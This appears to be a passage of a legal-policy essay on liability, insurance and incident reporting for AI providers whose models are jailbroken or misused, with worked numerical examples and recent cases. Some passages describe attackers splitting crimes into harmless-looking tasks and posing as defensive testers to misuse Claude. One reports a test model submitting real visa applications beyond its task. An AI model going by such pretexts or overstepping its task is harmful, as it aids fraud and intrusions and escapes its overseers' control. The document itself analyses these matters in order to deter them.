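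Utah's cybersecurity law has a better rule for the clinic case. A business loses its defense if it had actual notice of a threat, did not take known remedies within a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of that threat. The three reports of the jailbreak would meet this test, and the victims would not have to prove what anyone at the company was thinking. An AI statute should measure the reasonable time from the day the provider receives a report, so that the provider cannot excuse a delay by leaving the report unread.

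The RISE Act also ties the loss of immunity to the harm. A developer that discovers a serious new weakness has 30 days to update its documents, and loses its immunity if the missing update then causes an injury. Without this link, a trivial lapse in paperwork could expose a careful provider to every claim, and providers would spend their money on paperwork. But victims must prove that the missing update caused their injury, and their cases often fail on causation. The law could instead require the provider to prove that the lapse made no difference.

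The standard needs an expiry date too, since a safe harbor that stays at Full gives providers no reason to adopt the New safeguard. Ohio gives businesses a year to comply with a revised framework, but that keeps the standard current only if the publisher revises it. Under an early version of SB 813, certifiers would have served three-year terms, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. That is a long time given how quickly safeguards change. A statute could make the technical standard lapse after twelve months unless the commission renews or replaces it. Providers would then lose their protection if the commission did nothing, so they would have a reason to help with the update.

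Providers would lobby for extensions, as other industries do. The card networks postponed the chip deadline for fuel pumps from 2017 to 2020 and then to 2021 because replacing pumps was expensive. An extension that delays only the new requirements and keeps the old standard in force does less harm than one that suspends testing.

### A jailbreak test that a provider could fail

A provider can satisfy a publishing requirement without making its model harder to jailbreak. A condition based on results would have to be strict enough that some providers would fail it. The numbers here are only a starting point, and a commission would set different ones for weapons, hacking and fraud.

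- Outside testers need at least five hours to find a method that gets forbidden help across a whole category of requests.
- The provider blocks a reported jailbreak within seven days, and testers cannot revive it with small changes.
- The provider restricts at least 80 percent of test accounts that pursue a crime in harmless-looking pieces before they finish.
- The provider refuses no more than 0.5 percent of a sample of legitimate requests, many of them from security and medical work.

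A five-hour threshold would have separated the two models that the UK AI Security Institute compared in 2025. Its experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one and more than seven hours to jailbreak the other. Results depend on the testers' skill, so the same team should test every provider in the same season. The commission could raise the requirement each year to the level that the second-best provider reached the year before. One company's breakthrough would then not immediately disqualify the others, but all would have to keep improving.

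The seven-day limit would have mattered most in the clinic case. If a jailbreak leads to one theft every ten days on average, a provider that takes sixty days to fix it allows about six thefts, and one that takes seven days allows fewer than one. A provider rushing to meet the deadline may block everything that resembles the jailbreak, so the limit on over-refusal has to apply at the same time.

Testing that limit requires a large sample. Suppose one provider wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of legitimate requests and another refuses 0.7 percent. In a test of 1,000 such requests with a limit of five refusals, the better provider would fail about 21 percent of the time and the worse one would pass about 30 percent of the time. With 10,000 requests and a limit of fifty, the better provider would pass about 95 percent of the time and the worse one about 1 percent. The certifier should not let the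 provider decide which requests are legitimate.

The account test covers the method that the clinic's fraudster used. Some of the test accounts should go through customers like the software firm, because the provider knows less about the people using those accounts. Testers should use ordinary accounts that the provider cannot recognize, because it could apply tighter safeguards to accounts it believed were theirs. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and changed how the engine ran.

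Providers would still tune their safeguards to whatever the tests measured. Testers can limit this by keeping the test requests secret and replacing them each round. Publishing the results but not the methods would let business customers compare providers, and a provider that passed by a wide margin could advertise it.

Open-weight models could not pass most of these tests, because their developers cannot monitor or repair the copies people download. Ball suggests separate standards for them. Such a standard could test how much retraining it takes to restore an ability the developer removed. To get protection, the developer would have to show before release that the model added little to what criminals could already do.

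## Keeping the rule effective when the harm exceeds the provider's assets

A provider can lose no more in damages than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident. Owing $100,000 is no worse for him than owing $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

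A provider with few assets, like one facing a low enforcement rate, expects to pay for only part of the harm. Shavell finds that this weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that meets the due-care level still avoids liability entirely.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for the misuse of very dangerous abilities. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programs or do nothing. The totals below are in millions of dollars, and the last column assumes strict liability.

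| Program | Chance of disaster | Society's total | Company's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| $10 million | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| $50 million | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| $200 million | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The $200 million program is by far the best for society, but the strictly liable company chooses the $10 million one.

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the two better programs, but this is true only of the $50 million program. If the court treats that program as due care, the company can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than buying the $10 million program and risking its assets, at a total cost of $60 million. If the court requires the $200 million program, the $60 million option is cheaper, so the company does better to ignore the rule. The higher standard therefore leads to less care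 than the lower one. No jury could change this, because even a company with no safeguards expects to lose only $100 million.

A company needs far more assets before the $200 million program becomes its cheapest choice. With assets of A million dollars, the conditions are:

- under negligence, with that program as due care, 200 < 50 + 0.005A, so A must exceed $30 billion;
- under strict liability, 200 + 0.001A < 50 + 0.005A, so A must exceed $37.5 billion.

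Negligence does better only for companies with assets between those two figures, and only if victims can usually prove carelessness. If they succeed less than 80 percent of the time, the threshold under negligence rises above $37.5 billion.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's general counsel can tell executives that following best practice offers some protection from ruin, but he thinks the lawyer has no such argument under strict liability. That seems overstated, since a strictly liable company's lawyer can still say that better precautions make ruin less likely.

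*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability, when precautions cost money rather than effort. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that care is effectively cheaper in this case because the injurer might otherwise lose the money spent on it in a judgment. He notes that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. In Ramakrishnan's example, the effect changes each program's total by less than $1 million.

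### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. The company went public on November 19, 2026, and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its owners now have far more than $200 billion to lose. If they expected to pay for the whole disaster in the example, they would choose the $200 million program under strict liability. They might choose it even without liability, because a disaster that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost them $175 billion.

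A high valuation does more for deterrence than for compensation. Much of it reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe traced to the company's model could destroy that value before the victims collected anything.

Some disasters would cost even more than this sum. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, nine times Anthropic's value on its first day of trading.

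The problem is most serious for smaller developers. In mid-2025, Mistral was worth about $6 billion and Imbue about $1 billion, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. A rich company could also recreate the problem by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell's 1986 article suggests extending liability to others who have assets and can control the injurer. A statute could apply this to parent companies.

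### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, Weil proposes using smaller cases to make developers pay for part of the risk of disaster. A developer would owe punitive damages when its model causes harm that it can pay for but that is closely related to a disaster too large for it to pay for. If a jailbroken model helped someone make a toxin that injured two people, for example, the award would reflect the chance that the same weakness could have killed thousands.

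Suppose that in Ramakrishnan's example the $10 million program would leave ten such incidents, the $50 million program five and the $200 million program one. The strictly liable company with $5 billion would then choose the $200 million program if each incident cost it more than $32.5 million. Punitive damages of a little over twice the harm would be enough if each incident did $10 million of harm, but they would have to be more than thirty times the harm if each did $1 million. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above single-digit multiples of the harm would satisfy the Constitution, so this method works best when the warning incidents are serious.

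Courts now reserve punitive damages for especially reckless conduct, so a legislature would probably have to change the test. Judges would also have to decide which incidents count as warnings. The clinic theft shows that the provider's safeguards against ordinary intrusions were weak, but it provides little evidence about the risk of a biological attack. Some disasters may also happen without any earlier incident.

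### Making providers buy insurance

Companies with few assets have little reason to insure fully. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. A law can require the coverage, and the premium then turns an unlikely future loss into a present cost.

The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. Suppose the company in Ramakrishnan's example is strictly liable and has to buy that much, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $200 million with the $10 million program, $100 million with the $50 million program and $20 million with the $200 million program. Adding the programs' cost and the risk to the company's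 own $5 billion gives these totals:

- $10 million program: 10 + 200 + 50 = $260 million;
- $50 million program: 50 + 100 + 25 = $175 million;
- $200 million program: 200 + 20 + 5 = $225 million.

The company moves up to the $50 million program. It would need more than $32.5 billion of coverage to choose the best one.

If the insurer cannot judge the programs and charges the same premium for each, the company goes back to the $10 million program. For a smaller disaster that the policy covers in full, a flat premium would leave the company with no financial reason to take precautions. Economists call this reduction in care moral hazard. Shavell's 2005 article concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, requiring a minimum level of assets may work better than requiring insurance. In this example the minimum would be $37.5 billion, which would shut out small developers, including some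 whose models would do more good than harm.

Insurance can also reduce risk by making companies do less of a dangerous activity. Trout points out that even crude premiums, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, rise as it takes on more risk. This works best under strict liability, because under negligence a careful company's premium should be low no matter how widely it offers the model.

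### Whether insurers price safeguards or exclude AI

So far, insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Insurers need not use an approved exclusion, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

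These policies mainly cover businesses that use AI. In the clinic case, an exclusion could leave the small software firm without insurance for the theft, so the victims would depend even more on the provider.

The providers themselves are poorly insured too. CSIS puts OpenAI's coverage at roughly $300 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Some of the worst misuse is probably uninsured, because existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid could fall under more than one of these exclusions.

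A few insurers do look at safeguards. Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley requires customers to answer questions about how they govern their AI. But CSIS finds that such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That could cover thefts like the clinic's but only a tiny fraction of a $200 billion disaster.

Views on whether this will improve depend partly on how one reads the history of cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, presents it as an example to follow, because cyber insurers ask detailed questions about security and charge less for better safeguards. CSIS is less impressed, since the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to check the answers. Trout, who works for a company that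 sells AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain controls. He expects AI to be easier to test than nuclear plants were, because an insurer can hire people to attack a model. It could then charge less for a model that takes longer to jailbreak.

Insurers can also cut their losses by paying for better lawyers. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He prefers liability without fault for catastrophes because insurers would gain less from such tactics. A negligence rule works better when a company has few assets and no insurance, but strict liability seems to work better with compulsory insurance.

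### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each large plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the owners' liability ends and Congress decides whether to compensate victims further.

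Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance, with the cap keeping premiums affordable. But because nobody else would be liable, resellers would face no liability for catastrophes, even if they never checked who their customers were.

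A low cap would also create the judgment-proof problem for companies that otherwise wouldn't have it. With a $16 billion cap, even a trillion-dollar company in Ramakrishnan's example would choose the $50 million program over the $200 million one, because its total cost would be $130 million instead of $216 million. The cap would have to exceed $37.5 billion to make the best program worthwhile. Trout's paper mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably reduce companies' activity without making them more careful.

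Pooling gives companies a reason to watch each other, since each pays for the others' disasters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to federal regulators, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout's 2026 article recommends that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He warns that large companies may otherwise insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would not be independent enough to restrain them.

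Nuclear insurers also estimated risk surprisingly well with little data. In the 1970s, they put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. Serious incidents have since become far rarer, but partly because federal regulators also license and inspect every plant. Reactors also change far more slowly than AI models, and a pool of a handful of AI developers would spread losses much less than one covering more than 90 reactors.

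CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, for AI losses too large for private insurers. This would help victims, but unless the government charged premiums based on each provider's safeguards, taxpayers would bear the risk and providers would have no new reason to reduce it.

### Rules that apply before release

A regulator can penalize a company for missing safeguards before any disaster. Suppose it requires the $200 million program and can close a company that lacks it. Under negligence, the $5 billion company would save $140 million by buying the $10 million program instead. If the regulator had more than a 3 percent chance of catching it, the expected loss from closure would exceed that saving. A court can take the same $5 billion only after a disaster, which has a 1 percent chance.

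Safety rules require the regulator to know which safeguards work, and Shavell notes that they do not make companies pay for the harm that still occurs. Weil objects that rules and approvals require agreement about risks that experts dispute, and that a company has little incentive to improve its system once regulators have approved it. Liability avoids both of the problems Weil raises, but it cannot make a company worth $5 billion take full account of a risk of $200 billion in harm.

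Ramakrishnan also thinks liability alone is inadequate. He calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. In *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, Sellers (2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model and also asked for mandatory checks on AI. Such checks matter most for risks like biological attacks, where the harm could exceed any provider's assets. For thefts like the clinic's, most providers can afford the damages, so liability can still influence how much they spend on safeguards.

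## Avoiding a penalty for providers that monitor and keep records

Account monitoring is the safeguard most likely to have caught the clinic's fraudster, but it also creates evidence against the provider. If a reviewer had flagged his account and then done nothing, the patients' lawyer would show the jury the flag, while a provider that never reviewed accounts would have no such record to explain. Hosts faced the same problem under the DMCA's knowledge test.

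### What a provider risks by looking

Logs can show that a particular model helped a particular criminal, and test results can show that the provider knew about a weakness. A published report can show both, and victims can learn from it whom to sue. The same records can also help the provider, since logs may show that the model refused and tests are evidence of care.

Ramakrishnan worries that the risks often outweigh these benefits. A company that investigates its product gives plaintiffs evidence that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals test their products anyway, partly because regulators can demand it. AI developers have faced much less of that pressure.

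Suppose a provider's users cause $20 million of harm a year, and a monitoring system that costs $3 million would cut this to $12 million. The system's records would also raise the share of harm that victims can trace to the provider from 40 to 60 percent, and the share of traced cases in which they can prove carelessness from 50 to 75 percent. The table shows the provider's expected total cost in millions of dollars.

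| Rule | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Strict liability | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Strict liability, awards a quarter higher if records show knowledge | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Negligence, every provider must keep the records | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Strict liability, every provider must keep the records | 12.0 | 10.2 |

Monitoring would save society $5 million a year, but the provider avoids it under the first three rules. It monitors under the last two because victims have the same evidence whether or not it does, so the only remaining effect of monitoring is to reduce the harm.

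Whether a safe harbor discourages monitoring depends on its conditions. If a provider qualifies by publishing a protocol and loses protection only through recklessness, it benefits from not reviewing accounts, because it can hardly be reckless about an account nobody reviewed. Utah's rule, which removes the defense from a business that ignores a known threat, has the same weakness unless the business must also look for threats. Testing how many criminal accounts a provider catches would create that duty, because no provider could pass without monitoring.

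### Whether strict liability removes the reason not to look

Supporters of strict liability can argue that a provider has no reason to hide its carelessness if it has to pay either way. In the example, strict liability halves the extra cost of monitoring, from $4.4 million to $2.2 million. The other $2.2 million remains because logs still help victims trace the harm. If logs did not improve tracing, a strictly liable provider would pay $7.8 million in total with monitoring and $8 million without it.

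Ramakrishnan calls strict liability a partial solution at most, because evidence of bad conduct still exposes the company to punitive damages, and an angry jury may award more for pain and suffering. If such evidence raises awards by a quarter, the extra cost of monitoring rises back to $4 million. Legislatures could abolish these awards, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback because ordinary damages alone often deter too little.

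Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can favor riskier releases. Suppose a hosted model would cause $10 million of harm, of which victims could trace 60 percent, while an open-weight version would cause $30 million, of which they could trace 15 percent. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $6 million for the hosted model and $4.5 million for the open one. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for a carefully hosted model, but a jury might find the open release careless. Ramakrishnan says strict liability has no similar deterrent. That is overstated, because the open release would cost the developer more than the hosted one if victims could trace more than 20 percent of its harm.

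### What negligence suits reveal

*An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, argues that negligence suits bring a company's decisions into the open. Regulators, customers and journalists can use what such a suit reveals, whereas a strict liability plaintiff can win without investigating those decisions. Ramakrishnan cites research that found private lawsuits played a direct part in starting car recalls.

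He accepts that the argument has force but keeps his behavioral malfunction doctrine, because he thinks it may be wrong to make people with good claims bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Plaintiffs also have reasons to investigate under any rule, because evidence of serious wrongdoing raises awards. The complaints against OpenAI partly support him, since they include detailed allegations about rushed testing. But those plaintiffs are suing under a system where negligence matters, so their complaints are weak evidence of what plaintiffs would do if it didn't.

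Negligence suits can reveal only what a company recorded, and a company that may have to disclose its records has a reason to keep fewer. Jacob and Shapira's argument is therefore stronger when the law also requires companies to keep records.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and the company did not alert police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. After the attack, OpenAI said it had banned the account in 2025 but had not seen the imminent and credible threat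 that its policy required for a referral to police. It later said she had opened a second account.

The plaintiffs disagree about who decided against calling the police. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended the call and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that plaintiffs in earlier suits blame the company's global affairs team. OpenAI denies those claims, and no court has tested either account.

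Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in September, before British Columbia sued. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the shooter. The province wants money for recovery costs, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It says "one telephone call to the RCMP," the national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

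That will be hard to prove, because the flag came eight months before the attack and police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns.

In September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The location matters for Ramakrishnan's point about angry juries because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 per person.

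OpenAI filed another motion on December 7, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that, days earlier, a judge had refused to seal the shooter's conversations as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. By that count, the refusal training seems to have often worked, but a jury might also see each refusal as a sign of danger.

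If the court rules that OpenAI owed no duty, providers will have no legal reason to warn anyone. If it rules that the duty begins once staff recognize a threat, a provider can avoid the duty by not reviewing conversations. The rule for therapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a therapist that he would kill a woman and later did. A California statute now protects a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to warn the intended victim and the police. The rule works for therapists because they cannot treat patients without listening to them, but a provider can run a chatbot without anyone reading the conversations.

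To reward both detection and warning, a rule would therefore have to require providers to look for serious threats of violence, so that they gained no advantage from ignorance. A provider that found a credible threat and promptly told the police would not be liable for what happened next, or for an honest mistake about the user. A provider that did not look would be treated as if it knew what reasonable monitoring would have found. The duty should also cover threats against a place such as a school, since an attacker may not name a victim.

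Even a carefully designed duty to warn can backfire. In a 2014 comparison of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because patients disclosed less or therapists avoided treating dangerous people. Similarly, users who expect a chatbot to report them may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

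### What monitoring finds and what it costs in privacy

Providers' own reports show that monitoring can catch people like the clinic's fraudster. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, and demand ransoms. That November it reported a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty targets. The attackers had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, much as the fraudster did. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities, but a few intrusions had already succeeded.

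OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting on them publicly in February 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it said three Chinese AI companies had used to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic may have searched thoroughly because its own business was at stake, but the case shows that a provider can link thousands of accounts, including resold ones.

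Companies choose which cases to publish and cannot count the ones they missed, so their reports show that monitoring sometimes works but not what share of misuse it catches.

More monitoring would also put more innocent people under suspicion. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100 million users are planning serious violence, and a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and missed no real threats, the police would still receive about 1,000 wrong reports and 900 correct ones.

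Stored conversations can also end up with people who have no role in safety. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in 2025 to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. A law that requires safety logs should bar their use in unrelated lawsuits.

### Protecting incident reports

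The federal government moved from threats to incentives within weeks. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. Because Anthropic had reported the episode itself (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), other companies could have concluded that reporting brings trouble.

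On November 12 task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) attributes this to an official who asked not to be named. The officials reportedly said older enforcement thresholds could be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information.

A presidential memo in December went further, giving agencies 12 months to arrange protection for people and companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities or incidents, according to 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, which cites Bloomberg. Companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. The memo builds on a 2015 law, due to expire on December 11, that protects companies when they share cyber threat information with the government.

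Limits on regulatory penalties would not stop the clinic's patients from suing under state law. A provider that mainly fears private lawsuits would still worry that its report could be used as evidence.

Banking law protects this kind of report without hiding the facts behind it. Banks must report suspicious transactions. Nobody can sue them for doing so or obtain the report in a civil case, but plaintiffs can still get the account records. The same rule would let a provider report the clinic fraud candidly while leaving its logs available to the patients. Such a rule can also produce too many reports. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could examine closely.

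The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July 2026, would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. These incidents are theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

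Neither the clinic fraud nor the Tumbler Ridge threats would qualify as a catastrophic risk. That requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property loss, from a single incident involving specified weapons or a model acting without human control.

The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, so a developer that monitors less has fewer incidents to report. The bill partly corrects this by requiring the largest developers to have their risk monitoring assessed by licensed outside organizations. Those organizations would receive broad immunity from lawsuits. The reporting provisions give developers no similar protection, though they require officials to restrict access to the reports.

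### Rules for tests, missing logs and outside researchers

Legislatures could also limit how plaintiffs use safety tests. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, plaintiffs cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule does not cover tests conducted before the accident. A complete ban on using those tests would protect a provider that found a jailbreak and ignored it. A narrower rule would bar plaintiffs from using a test result to support punitive damages if the provider fixed the weakness within a set time, but let them use it if the provider did nothing.

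Courts need a different rule for missing logs. Federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the defendant only if the defendant destroyed them to keep them from the other side, and the duty to preserve records normally begins when a company expects a lawsuit. A provider that routinely deletes all its logs after 30 days would therefore normally avoid this penalty. In IBM's 2025 survey, organizations took about six months on average to notice a data breach, so the clinic's evidence would probably be gone by the time it noticed the breach.

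A statute could require providers to keep ordinary conversations for a year, and safety flags and the decisions about them for longer. If a provider lacked the required records, the court would presume that the missing records would have helped the victim. The result would be close to the last two rows of the table, where monitoring is worthwhile for the provider under either standard. This rule would protect privacy better than the six-year rule in the Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill.

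Outside researchers can give a provider notice of a weakness that it did not look for. But testing jailbreaks often breaks the terms of service, and the provider can respond by closing researchers' accounts or threatening to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to do this to researchers acting in good faith. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue.

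Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially, but officials would only have to review reports from developers. A stronger law would protect researchers who avoid harming real people, report a jailbreak privately and give the provider a fixed time to repair it before publishing. If a provider lost its safe harbor for ignoring such a report, it would have a reason to discourage researchers from testing, so the law should also forbid providers from closing researchers' accounts in retaliation.
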